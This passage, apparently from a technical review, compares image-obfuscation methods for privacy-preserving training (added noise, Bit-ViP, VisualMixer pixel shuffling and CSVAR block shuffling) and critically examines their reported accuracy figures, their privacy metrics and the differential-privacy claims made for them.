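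These losses are small partly because two thirds of the pixels were unchanged. The same noise power spread evenly over every pixel would have a σ of 43, but noise on scattered pixels is easier to remove. Unchanged pixels are the majority in about 86% of 3 by 3 neighbourhoods, so replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood removes much of the noise. A network can learn to do something similar. When Zhang and colleagues treated only half of the pictures, the network also had 25,000 clean ones to learn from. They do not say whether the pictures used to measure accuracy had noise.

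### The same noise strength, two very different losses

Li and colleagues compared their shuffling method with adding noise. They report that ShuffleNet, another lightweight network, reached only 40.5% accuracy with noise of σ² = 100 (σ = 10), and conclude that this much noise makes the dataset useless. With noise five times as strong (σ = 50), the same network scored higher on all three datasets they name: 58.91% on MNIST, 52.06% on CIFAR-10 and 48.75% on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

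More noise should not raise accuracy, so the 40.5% must come from a different kind of test. Li and colleagues do not name the dataset they used for it. On ImageNet-100 they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions, and the 40.5% may count only the top prediction. The two values of σ may also be on different scales. The 40.5% is therefore not a usable estimate of how much σ = 10 lowers accuracy.

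*CSVAR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also compares a shuffling method with noise of σ = 50. Chen, Ma and colleagues used federated learning, in which several clients each train a network on their own pictures and a server combines the results. The table lists their accuracies beside those of Li and colleagues, who trained each network in one place.

| Dataset | Network | One place, plain | One place, σ = 50 | Federated, plain | Federated, σ = 50 |
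|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 99.27% | 61.36% | 97.42% | 97.09% |
| MNIST | ShuffleNet | 98.93% | 58.91% | 96.88% | 95.44% |
| MNIST | MobileNet | 97.21% | 51.48% | 97.08% | 96.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 97.23% | 62.74% | 84.24% | 80.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 86.87% | 52.06% | 85.09% | 82.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 81.37% | 59.77% | 85.18% | 80.03% |

Noise on the pixels can't explain a loss of about 40 points in accuracy on MNIST. The digits are nearly white strokes on a black background, so the two differ in brightness by about five times σ. Ignoring the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, a program that called every pixel above 127 white and the rest black would get about 0.5% wrong, or 4 of the 784 pixels in a picture, and the digit would be as easy to read as before.

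Li and colleagues added noise both to the pictures and to the feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that one layer of a network passes to the next. An owner who only adds noise to pictures before uploading them does not add this second noise. In a footnote, Li and colleagues say that differential privacy does not support batch normalisation, which may have affected the accuracy. Batch normalisation, a common step in networks, rescales values by their average and spread over the current batch. This makes the result for one picture depend on the others, so it conflicts with DP-SGD, which needs a separate gradient for each example. A network can still use batch normalisation on noisy pictures, which it can process like any others.

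The training speeds also suggest that the baseline involved more than training on noisy images. Under the baseline, ResNet processed 188 images a second instead of 600, and MobileNet processed 92 instead of 1,071. Noise already stored in the image files would not slow training. A slowdown of this size fits DP-SGD, or noise generated inside the network at every step.

The lack of batch normalisation is probably not the whole explanation, because VGG, an older network whose original design has no batch normalisation, also fell from 82.64% to 53.89% on CIFAR-10. Federated training does not explain the gap between the papers either, because it usually makes learning harder. When Li and colleagues tried it on plain CIFAR-10 pictures, their ResNet scored 70.83%, compared with 97.23% when trained in one place. Federated training should therefore have lowered Chen and colleagues' accuracy on noised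 pictures, but their ResNet scored almost 18 points higher on them than the one trained in one place.

The federated results therefore give the better estimate of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 50, which is 3 to 5 points. Li and colleagues argue that shuffling preserves accuracy much better than noise does, but their noise baseline probably exaggerates the difference. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues give ε, so their results don't show how much accuracy would be lost at a given level of differential privacy. They also don't state whether the test pictures had noise on them.

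Noise reduced accuracy more on faces in Chen and colleagues' tests. ResNet's accuracy fell from 89.75% to 65.50%, ShuffleNet's from 85.50% to 77.25%, and MobileNet's from 86.75% to 78.75%. They call the dataset CelebA, which contains more than 10,000 celebrities, but they describe it as 400 greyscale pictures of 40 people, which matches the much smaller AT&T face database. With about ten pictures of each person, a network has few examples from which to learn to tell variation in the face from noise.

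All six face scores are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, or one picture in 400, so the test seems to have covered all 400 pictures in the collection. Chen and colleagues may have rotated which pictures they held back from training, or tested the networks partly on pictures used to train them. In the second case, accuracy on new pictures of the same people would be lower.

### Networks that have learned the noise

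A network classifies noisy pictures much more accurately if it was trained with the same kind of noise. Parnami and colleagues tested this in few-shot learning, where a network already trained on many other classes sorts new pictures into five classes, given five examples of each. Random guessing would be 20% accurate. On clean pictures, a small network scored 99% for handwritten characters, about 90% for celebrity faces and 61% for everyday objects.

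Parnami and colleagues then added noise to both the examples and the pictures to classify, with σ between 40 and 200. Networks trained on noised pictures were much more accurate than networks trained on clean ones on all three collections. In most settings, accuracy rose further when they put a denoiser in front of the classifier and trained the two together. The denoiser is a small network that estimates the noise and subtracts it. For characters and faces, it improved accuracy by at most about 5% of the score without it, even at σ = 200.

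They ran the same test with DP-Pix, at the weak setting of ε = 3 and m = 1. As the blocks grew, accuracy on faces and objects first rose and then fell, because larger blocks need less noise but also remove more detail. Accuracy was higher with blocks of 4 by 4 and 6 by 6 pixels, where the noise scale is only about 5 and 2 grey levels. Most of the remaining loss at those sizes probably comes from the averaging, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall with noise strong enough to hide a larger object. On the characters, which are only 28 pixels wide, accuracy fell with every increase in block size.

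Training on noisy images probably helps because it changes the first layers of the network. The filters in these layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, such as edges, and noise creates such differences everywhere. In a network trained only on clean photographs, the filters respond to noise as if it were texture. Training on noisy images favours filters that average over a wider area, which cancels much of the noise.

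*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and networks recognise distorted images. People did better than ordinary networks on nearly all of the distortions tested. A network trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but still did very badly on others. For example, training on scattered black and white specks did not help with uniform noise. In 2021, however, Geirhos and colleagues reported that the best networks, many of them trained on far larger collections of images, did better than people on most of their distorted test sets.

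A classifier can learn from noised pictures that people find hard to read, which helps the owner but also helps a curious server that trains its own network on the same noise. Parnami and colleagues measured how well a face recogniser trained on clean photographs could name 1,000 people. It was right for 68.12% of clean pictures but only 8.54% of pictures with noise of σ = 40. When they ran the noised pictures through their denoiser first, the rate rose by 33.55 points. The low rate without the denoiser is therefore a poor measure of how much of each face the noise had hidden.

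Training on noised images doesn't always improve accuracy. Croft and colleagues trained recognisers on the output of their face generator, which adds noise to facial features instead of pixels. A recogniser trained on noised faces identified more people correctly than one trained on clean faces when the noise was light, but fewer when it was heavier (ε below about 300). Croft and colleagues think the heavier noise destroyed many of the patterns a network would otherwise learn from the training pictures.

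### When the classifier's task is to name the person

In most of these experiments, a high score means that the pictures are still useful. Croft and colleagues instead use the score to measure how badly the obfuscation has failed, because the task is to name the person in the picture.

They took pictures of roughly 500 people from FaceScrub, a collection of faces with varied backgrounds, lighting and poses. They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels, pixelized it, and added differentially private noise. They then trained FaceNet, a face recognition network, on three noised versions of each of ten pictures per person. With pixelization blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, FaceNet correctly identified fewer than 2% of the test faces at every noise level, including levels so low that the noise had almost no effect.

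The pixelization alone was enough to stop FaceNet, so this test can't show whether the noise added any protection. It also doesn't show that blocks of this size always hide a face, since Fan's network could identify 77.5% of 40 people after DP-Pix. But Fan's test had far fewer people to choose from, and FaceScrub pictures of one person vary a great deal. Croft and colleagues warn that a different recognition network might give different results.

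Their pixel experiments also do not show how much accuracy a useful classifier would lose because of the noise. They measured utility by how closely the noised picture resembled the original, using SSIM and squared pixel differences, and did not train a network for a harmless task. Blurring a noised picture always made it more similar to the original by SSIM, but this does not show that a network could classify it better.

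Croft and colleagues did test harmless tasks with the face generator. They obfuscated portraits of about 70 people from each of two collections, then gave them to existing networks that recognise gender and facial expression. When they added noise to all the features, gender recognition became worse as identity became harder to recognise. They then built a generator that takes gender as a separate input, and left that input free of noise. Gender recognition improved greatly and in some cases was better than on the original photographs, probably because the generator drew the features typical of each gender more clearly than they appear in real faces. Supplying expression separately gave similar results. An owner can therefore avoid much of the loss of accuracy if the useful information is known in advance and can be separated from the secret. It is hard to see how to do this for an X-ray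 when the classifier has to find the disease.

### Noise in the binary digits

Bit-ViP, a method Tanwar and colleagues published in June 2026, adds most of its noise to the pixels' bits. It processes each video frame and colour channel separately, in six steps.

1. It divides the frame into blocks. Tanwar and colleagues tried sizes from 5 by 5 to 40 by 40 pixels.
2. It writes each pixel value as eight binary digits and separates the block into eight bit-planes, each containing one digit of every pixel. Take the block with 200 and 210 above 220 and 230, from the grid at the start. All four values contain 128 and 64, so the top two planes consist entirely of ones. The plane for 32 has 0, 0 above 0, 1, and the plane for 16 has 0, 1 above 1, 0. The program changes only these four planes, which hold about 94% of the information in a picture.
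3. It factors each of the four planes into a product $QR$. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal.
4. It adds a random number to every entry of $Q$ and $R$. The size of these numbers depends on a point from the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different paths:

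$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 28x - y - xz, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

5. It multiplies the two noisy factors together, rescales the result to the range from 0 to 1, and turns every value above the average into a one and the rest into zeros. This gives a new bit-plane.
6. It reassembles the pixels from their eight planes and changes each one again with the exponential mechanism. This is a differentially private procedure that draws a new value at random and favours values close to the old one.

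The fifth step removes information that pixelization and shuffling preserve. The top plane contains only ones in a uniformly bright block and only zeros in a uniformly dark block. After noise and thresholding at the average, both have roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros, so the two blocks end up with similar brightness. The fourth step may remove even more. With the constants that Tanwar and colleagues give, the random numbers often exceed 100, whereas no entry of $Q$ is larger than 1. Unless the program scales the noise down, very little of the original plane is left.

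Tanwar and colleagues tested the method on two collections of video clips, HMDB51, which covers 51 activities, and UCF101, which covers 101. The table gives the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time on HMDB51 and 1% on UCF101. Bimof is the same group's earlier version of the method, without the exponential mechanism.

| Frames | HMDB51 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|
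| Plain | 68.7% | 79.1% |
| Reduced to low resolution | 64.4% | 74.6% |
| Bimof, 5 by 5 blocks | 65.8% | 77.1% |
| Bimof, 40 by 40 blocks | 59.8% | 68.3% |
| Bit-ViP, 5 by 5 blocks | 52.5% | 71.1% |
| Bit-ViP, 40 by 40 blocks | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| DP-Pix | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Encrypted | 10.2% | 14.5% |

Bit-ViP lowers classifier accuracy by 8 to 28 points, depending on the collection and the block size. The comparison with Bimof suggests that much of this loss comes from the exponential mechanism. Bit-ViP scores 6 to 13 points below Bimof with small blocks and 12 to 19 points below it with large ones.

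The result for encrypted frames casts some doubt on the whole table. A network should do no better than chance on properly encrypted frames, yet it reached 14.5% accuracy on UCF101, about 15 times chance. Either the encryption leaked information about the frames, or the network identified the activity from something other than their content. In the second case, the other scores are probably too high as well.

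Bit-ViP is also slow, though Tanwar and colleagues call it lightweight. On their workstation, it took 81 seconds to obfuscate a 256-by-256-pixel picture with small blocks and 1.1 seconds with large ones. At those rates, an hour of video at 25 frames a second would take about 85 days with small blocks and 28 hours with large ones.

### What Bit-ViP's ε covers

Tanwar and colleagues used ε = 0.5 and claim differential privacy for each block. Their definition compares two blocks that have already gone through the first five steps. That is not a weakness in itself, because if the last step makes any two such blocks hard to tell apart, it does the same for the originals behind them. But the noise in their proof does not fit their accuracy results. The proof divides ε among the $T$ pixels of a block. If a pixel has the value $x$, the probability of replacing it with $r$ is then proportional to

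$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,|r - x|}{2 \cdot 255 \cdot T}\right).$$

For a block of 5 by 5 pixels, the exponent is never below −0.01. The most likely new value is therefore at most 1% more likely than the least likely one, and the frame would look like television static. A network could hardly learn anything from such frames, let alone recognise 71.1% of the activities, so the noise in the experiments must have been much weaker than in the proof.

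The proof also limits the output to a range that the program calculates from the picture's own contrast. A high-contrast picture can therefore produce values that a lower-contrast picture cannot, and no finite ε allows this.

Even if the proof were sound, ε = 0.5 would apply to a whole frame only when two frames differ in a single block. A greyscale frame of 200 by 200 pixels has 1,600 small blocks, so ε would be 800 for two frames that differ in every block. With the largest blocks, the frame has 25 and ε would be 12.5. Tanwar and colleagues compare their loss of accuracy with that of another group's differentially private classifier, which reached about 88% at ε = 8. That figure comes from private training, so it doesn't show what accuracy to expect from noised pictures.

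## Classifier accuracy when pixels are shuffled at random

Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so a network trained on shuffled pictures loses only information about where the pixels were, and the window size determines how much. Li and colleagues trained ShuffleNet on pictures shuffled in windows of different sizes and calculated the Visual Feature Entropy (VFE), their score of pixel disorder, for two sample pictures. The network's accuracy on plain pictures was 85.4%.

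| Window size | Accuracy | VFE, first picture | VFE, second picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.8% | 96.39 | 94.27 |
| 7 | 64.6% | 118.44 | 107.62 |
| 8 in flat areas, 2 in busy ones | 69.59% | 116.51 | 110.98 |
| Whole image | 1.93% | 131.20 | 132.91 |

The dataset was probably ImageNet-100, scored by top-5 accuracy, because ShuffleNet's accuracy on plain images there was 85.34% in the main results. The noise baseline is also more doubtful, because ShuffleNet scored 48.7% with a noise variance of 50 and 48.75% with what the main results call a σ of 50. If these are the same test, the real σ was about 7. That would explain why the network seemed to do worse at σ² = 100 than at "σ = 50", but it would make the large losses on MNIST even harder to believe.

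### Why small windows do little harm

A convolutional network multiplies each small patch of a picture, often 3 by 3 pixels, by a grid of learned weights called a filter and adds up the results. It uses the same filter at every position, merges neighbouring outputs into a coarser grid, and repeats the process. Shuffling pixels within 2 by 2 windows moves each pixel at most one place in any direction. This damages fine texture, but a filter that averages over a few pixels gives nearly the same output as before, and averaging each window of a 224 by 224 picture still gives its exact 112 by 112 thumbnail. With 7 by 7 windows, a 3 by 3 patch inside a window holds an arbitrary selection of that window's pixels, so the first layers can no longer detect edges or textures finer than the window. The thumbnail also shrinks to 32 by 32.

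After a whole-image shuffle, every patch is a random sample of the entire picture, so the network can learn only from how often each colour occurs. That may be enough to separate a polar bear on snow from a frog in grass, but not a cat from a dog. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) describes an experiment that swapped each pixel with a random one nearby. As the permitted distance grew, the 3 by 3 filters captured fewer features, and accuracy soon fell to the level of a network trained on fully shuffled pictures. Accuracy fell considerably further when the network had only one colour channel, which suggests that colour makes up for some of the lost shape information.

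Ranke and colleagues come closest to an independent check. They trained a 34-layer ResNet from scratch on fresh shuffles of animal photographs. Its accuracy stayed near the 87.00% it reached on unshuffled images when pixels were shuffled within small windows, but fell to 27.75% when they were shuffled across the whole image. Guessing would give 6.67%, so the network kept about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. They ran each setting only once, but the gap is too large for random variation between runs to explain.

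Li and colleagues' 1.93% accuracy for a whole-image shuffle is much lower than that result would suggest. With 100 classes, random guessing would put the right one in the top five about 5% of the time, and colour alone should help a network do better. Either the training failed, or this score counts only the top prediction.

The effect of a window size depends on the size of the picture. Windows of 8 by 8 pixels leave a 52 by 52 thumbnail of Ranke and colleagues' 416-pixel pictures, but only a 4 by 4 thumbnail of a CIFAR-10 picture. For clean test pictures, the best evidence comes from Raynal and colleagues, who combined shuffling with mixing on 256-pixel pictures of cats and dogs. With a weight of 0.75 on the main picture, accuracy was 92.75% with mixing alone. Adding shuffling lowered it to 88.35% with 4 by 4 windows and 80.45% with 8 by 8 windows.

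### Visual Feature Entropy

VFE adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a picture $I$ that is $N_1$ pixels wide and $N_2$ high,

$$\text{VFE}(I) = \frac{F}{N_1 N_2} \sum_{x,y} \Big[ \big(I(x{+}1,y) - I(x,y)\big)^2 + \big(I(x,y{+}1) - I(x,y)\big)^2 \Big],$$

where $F$ is a scaling constant, normally 1. For a colour picture, Li and colleagues average the score over the three channels. Despite the name, it has little to do with entropy in information theory, which depends on how probable each outcome is.

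In the 4 by 4 grid at the start, the lower-left window has 50 and 60 above 70 and 80. Its horizontal differences are 10 and 10 and its vertical differences are 20 and 20, so the sum of their squares is 1,000. Shuffling changes the window to 80 and 50 above 60 and 70, which raises the sum to 30² + 10² + 20² + 20² = 1,800. In the upper-left window, the sum happens to be 1,000 both before and after shuffling. For the whole grid, VFE rises from 5,850 to about 6,888. About nine tenths of each figure comes from the sharp boundary between the dark and bright halves, the only feature still visible after the shuffle.

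The published VFE values are on a different scale. Shuffling a whole photograph whose neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9 should multiply its VFE by about ten, but Li and colleagues report values of about 90 for plain pictures and about 130 for fully shuffled ones. Their values may still rank pictures correctly, though it isn't clear how they calculated them.

Li and colleagues reason that more disorder leaves fewer features for a person to recognise. This holds when comparing stronger and weaker shuffles of the same photograph, but as a general measure of privacy, VFE fails in simple cases. A black-and-white checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has the highest possible VFE, about 130,000, though its pattern is perfectly regular. Shuffling its pixels roughly halves its VFE. Doubling the contrast of a photograph quadruples its VFE without hiding anything, if no values are clipped.

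VFE also doesn't measure whether anyone can undo the change, because the formula uses only the obfuscated picture. A keyed shuffle has the same expected VFE as a new random one, even if the owner publishes the key with the picture. Attackers have restored scrambled pictures. *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack* (2022) describes one method for pictures whose blocks and pixels were both shuffled. *r-local sensing* (2021) reports restoring scrambled face photographs to within about 10 grey levels per pixel, given a statistical summary of unscrambled pictures of the same person.

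VFE also does not reflect the fact that shuffling leaves the frequency of each pixel value unchanged. Li and colleagues say that a method without added noise is not susceptible to attacks based on statistical features, but Tanwar and colleagues treat the use of pixel frequency as an attack in itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal security proof, and they did not test whether people recognise fewer pictures as VFE rises.

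### How VisualMixer chooses its windows

Li and colleagues' full method, VisualMixer, uses VFE to choose a window size for each part of a picture. The owner first sets a lower limit on window size, meant to guarantee enough disorder, and an upper limit, meant to protect accuracy.

For the lower limit, Li and colleagues assume that pixel values are normally distributed and that neighbouring pixels are independent after shuffling. They conclude that a window size of $w$ gives an average VFE of $2w(w-1)$, so an owner who wants a VFE of 112 would choose a window size of 8. But their sample pictures have a VFE of about 95 at a window size of 2, where the formula predicts 4, and between 108 and 118 at a window size of 7, where it predicts 84.

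The derivation has two mistakes. It drops the contrast of the picture, and it divides by the number of windows where the definition divides by the number of pixels. The correct average is easy to find and needs no assumption about the distribution. After a random shuffle, the expected squared difference between any two positions in a window is $2s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the window's pixel values. The window has $w(w-1)$ horizontal pairs of neighbours and as many vertical ones. Dividing by its $w^2$ pixels gives

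$$\frac{2w(w-1) \cdot 2s^2}{w^2} = 4s^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{w}\right).$$

This leaves out pairs that cross from one window to the next. For a given variance, the average is $2s^2$ at a window size of 2 and $3.5s^2$ at 8, and it never exceeds $4s^2$. A low-contrast picture may fall short of the target at every window size, so the lower limit is a guarantee only if the owner calculates it separately for each picture.

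The upper limit comes from a simplified network with one 2 by 2 filter, whose weights are drawn from a normal distribution. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring outputs, follows the filter. Li and colleagues apply this to a 3 by 3 window and calculate the largest possible difference between two outputs. By simulation, they estimate the probability $\alpha_0$ that this difference stays below a chosen limit. They treat a larger window as $m^2$ independent copies, so the probability that all of them stay below the limit is $\alpha_0^{m^2}$. If the owner requires a probability of $\alpha$, the largest permitted window size is

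$$w_{\max} = 3 + 2\left\lfloor \sqrt{\frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \alpha_0}} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\alpha_0 = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, for instance, the square root is 4.7 and the limit is 11.

This calculation compares the two most different windows possible, which need not contain the same pixels, so it overstates the effect a shuffle can have. It also covers only one layer with random weights, while a real classifier has many layers with learned weights. The owner can use the formula to choose a number, but it doesn't bound how much accuracy the classifier loses.

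With an upper limit of 16 and a lower limit of 4, the program would process a 224 by 224 picture as follows.

1. It repeatedly halves the size of the region, rounding down to a power of two, until the size is within the upper limit. Here it divides the picture into regions of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. It calculates the VFE of each region and the median of these values.
3. If a region's VFE is at or below the median, the program shuffles it in windows half its size, here 8 by 8.
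4. If a region's VFE is above the median, the program splits it into four smaller regions and examines each of them in turn.
5. When a region is as small as the lower limit, the program shuffles it as a single window, here 4 by 4.

Flat regions such as sky therefore get large windows, and busy regions such as faces or foliage get small ones. This rule matches both the paper's algorithm and its explanation of the design, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

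Within each window, the program shuffles whole pixels and then shuffles the red, green and blue values separately. If a window is half pure red and half pure blue, about a quarter of its pixels will end up red, a quarter blue, a quarter magenta and a quarter black. The whole-pixel shuffle is unnecessary, because three separate random shuffles already produce every possible result with equal probability. The separate shuffles cannot increase VFE on average, as Li and colleagues say they do, because VFE treats each channel by itself and one random shuffle disorders a channel as much as two. They do hide which colours belonged together, a benefit that VFE does not measure.

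### Training with ST-Adam

Li and colleagues found that gradients fluctuated more on shuffled pictures, and that Adam, a widely used rule for updating a network's parameters, often settled on poor solutions. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient $g_t$ and another, $v_t$, of its square:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t, \qquad v_t = \gamma v_{t-1} + (1-\gamma) g_t^2.$$

Each parameter then changes by $-\eta\, m_t / (\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\gamma^t$. ST-Adam, Li and colleagues' version, leaves out these two corrections.

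They describe the resulting steps as more stable. But with the usual settings of β = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, leaving out the corrections makes the first step about three times as large and the tenth about 6.5 times as large. The difference almost disappears after a few thousand steps, so ST-Adam is close to ordinary Adam with a burst of large steps at the start. That may help a network escape a poor starting region, and in their training curves ST-Adam reached better accuracy and lower loss than Adam on all three datasets. They argue that it must converge, but they assume a convex loss function, one with a single valley, which neural networks do not have.

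### VisualMixer's accuracy

Li and colleagues report an average loss of 2.35 percentage points in accuracy across six networks and three datasets. ViT-B and Swin-T needed 50% more training epochs on shuffled pictures. Both are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on plain pictures, then on shuffled ones.

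| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 (top-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 99.87% → 99.14% | 98.63% → 92.35% | 74.54% → 72.98% |
| Swin-T | 98.72% → 98.70% | 92.33% → 85.73% | 84.80% → 81.12% |
| ResNet | 99.27% → 98.81% | 97.23% → 90.15% | 90.34% → 83.78% |
| ShuffleNet | 98.93% → 97.19% | 86.87% → 84.07% | 85.34% → 83.64% |
| MobileNet | 97.21% → 97.20% | 81.37% → 81.02% | 82.94% → 81.38% |
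| VGG | 99.51% → 98.12% | 82.64% → 82.63% | 74.02% → 73.88% |

The average understates the loss for good classifiers. MNIST is so easy that most networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on it. On CIFAR-10, the three networks that scored above 90% on plain pictures lost between 6.28 and 7.08 points, while the other three lost at most 2.80. ResNet's error rate rose about 3.6-fold, from 2.77% to 9.85%. VGG lost almost nothing, but its accuracy on plain pictures was low for a network that usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10, and a weak classifier relies less on the fine detail that shuffling destroys.

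Top-5 accuracy also understates the loss. In a separate test on ImageNet-100, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy fell 4.8 points, from 92.02% to 87.24%, while its top-1 accuracy fell 8.1 points, from 74.55% to 66.45%. After shuffling, the network seems able to narrow down the options but less able to choose between similar ones, as expected when fine detail is missing.

The window sizes behind these results are uncertain. With VisualMixer, ShuffleNet reached 83.64% on ImageNet-100, almost the same as the 83.8% for 2 by 2 windows in the earlier experiment and 14 points better than the mixture of 8 by 8 and 2 by 2 windows. ST-Adam may explain some of the improvement over that mixture. Or the program may have used small windows across most of each picture, which would have obfuscated the pictures only lightly. Li and colleagues say that windows of 6 or more occurred regularly, but they don't give the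 sizes for each test, so an owner can't tell how much protection came with the 2.35-point loss in accuracy.

Federated learning increased the average accuracy loss on MNIST to 2.9 points, from 0.7 when one machine held all the data. On CIFAR-10 the average loss was 2.7 points, but the networks were much less accurate to begin with.

Li and colleagues also tried object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it. Recall is the share of objects the network finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two. Here a box counts as right only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

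| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 | 0.601 → 0.602 | 0.534 → 0.415 | 0.562 → 0.441 |
| SSD | 0.631 → 0.556 | 0.594 → 0.418 | 0.504 → 0.372 |
| EfficientDet | 0.817 → 0.735 | 0.660 → 0.419 | 0.765 → 0.505 |

EfficientDet missed 34% of the objects in plain pictures and 58% in shuffled ones. A surveillance system that misses more than half of the objects would be of little use, although Li and colleagues emphasise the detector's fairly high precision. They suggest that a classifier can rely on background cues, while a detector needs exact boundaries, which shuffling blurs. Ranke and colleagues found a similar dependence on layout when a network had to estimate the angle between two rotated copies of a picture. The network's average error was 2.48 degrees on plain pictures. The error stayed close to that when pixels were shuffled within small windows, and approached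 the 90 degrees expected from random guessing when the shuffle covered the whole picture.

Li and colleagues released their code in 2024, but no other group appears to have published a replication of VisualMixer's accuracy results. Experiments by Ranke and colleagues support the general effect of window size, but they did not test VisualMixer's choice of windows or ST-Adam.

### CSVAR and intact blocks

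CSVAR, Chen and colleagues' 2025 method, keeps small blocks of pixels intact and moves the blocks around. It divides each picture into square regions whose side is the smallest power of two at or above the square root of the picture's longer side, in pixels. A 224-pixel picture has regions of 16 by 16 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 picture has regions of 8 by 8. It then calculates the variance of pixel values in each region, averaged over the colour channels, and finds the median across regions.

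A region with above-median variance contains 16 blocks, each a quarter of the region's width. The other regions contain four blocks, each half the region's width. The program shuffles the blocks within their region and then does the same for each colour channel separately. The client makes a new version of every picture for each epoch.

Intact blocks help a network classify a shuffled picture because they preserve small pieces of texture. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary networks still assigned high confidence to the correct class when test pictures were cut into patches and rearranged, even though the networks had not trained on such pictures. Their accuracy fell sharply only when the patches became too small.

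Chen and colleagues trained with federated learning and obtained these accuracies:

| Dataset | Network | Plain | CSVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 97.42% | 97.39% |
| MNIST | ShuffleNet | 96.88% | 95.67% |
| MNIST | MobileNet | 97.08% | 97.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 84.24% | 84.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 85.09% | 83.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 85.18% | 84.67% |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 89.75% | 85.25% |
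| Faces | ShuffleNet | 85.50% | 82.74% |
| Faces | MobileNet | 86.75% | 82.75% |

The paper gives the average loss in accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as 0.21%, but its own figures average 0.54 points, which is still small. On the face dataset, which is probably the 400-picture AT&T collection rather than CelebA, the loss was about 3.8 points. If the test covered all 400 pictures, the losses amount to 11 to 18 more wrong answers, too few to rank the networks reliably.

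Accuracy is good partly because CSVAR changes the flat regions so little. A flat region has four blocks, which can be arranged in only 24 orders, so about one flat region in 24 stays unchanged in a greyscale picture. An attacker could also try all 24 orders and keep the one in which the edges of the blocks match best. A busy region has 16 blocks and about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, though an attacker could still join the blocks piece by piece.

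### Where to shuffle most

VisualMixer and CSVAR both use small squares in busy areas. A small window in VisualMixer protects these areas weakly because each pixel stays close to where it started. CSVAR protects them strongly because it cuts a region of fixed size into more pieces when the blocks are small. VisualMixer therefore changes faces and text least and walls and sky most, while CSVAR does the reverse.

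Li and colleagues justify using smaller windows in busy regions and larger ones in flat regions by accuracy, since busy regions contain the structure a classifier needs. Their one direct test supports this: accuracy was 5 points higher with a mixture of 8 by 8 and 2 by 2 windows than with uniform 7 by 7 windows at a similar VFE. However, large windows in flat areas add little privacy, since a uniform sky looks the same after any shuffle. The allocation is inefficient even by VFE, because raising the window size from 2 to 8 increases the expected score by $1.5s^2$, which is tiny where the variance $s^2$ is tiny.

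CSVAR's allocation is easier to justify if the aim is to hide content. Pixel values vary strongly over short distances in eyes, lettering and the outlines of objects, so a method that has to protect some areas more than others should start there. But Chen and colleagues offer little evidence for using variance. They show one photograph of a bird, in which the high-variance regions coincide with its body and beak. Gravel and leaves also have high variance but usually reveal nothing private, and a faint shadow may be the most sensitive part of an X-ray despite having low variance. Because the program compares each region with the median, it also gives at least half of every picture weaker protection, even if the whole picture is a close-up of a face.

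Neither group tested its rule against the opposite one at equal accuracy, so there is no direct evidence about which gives the better trade-off. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation* (2026) describes a scheme that shuffles pixels and colour channels within small blocks, can use a different key for every image, and lets the owner choose what share of the blocks to scramble. Local detail may survive in the unscrambled blocks, where a reconstruction attack could recover it. The paper therefore recommends scrambling every block when privacy has priority, even though accuracy may fall. Scrambling every block seems the safer choice for an owner who cannot say in advance which parts of a picture are sensitive.

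### Attacks on the trained models

Both groups also tested whether someone with access to the trained network could learn about its training pictures. In one attack, a second network generates pictures and adjusts them until the classifier assigns them to a chosen class, such as one person's face. Li and colleagues report that this produced recognisable faces from a classifier trained on plain pictures and nothing identifiable from one trained with VisualMixer. Chen and colleagues obtained only noise-like patterns from networks trained with CSVAR, while digits and facial features remained visible after training with noise of σ = 50.

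These results are plausible, since a network that has never received a plain face can hardly reveal one in detail. They matter if the finished model becomes public, but they do not help against the curious server, which already has the shuffled pictures and need not reconstruct them from the model. Chen and colleagues also assume that an attacker may intercept the shuffled pictures on their way to the training machine, but they judged that risk only by looking at examples and did not try to restore any.

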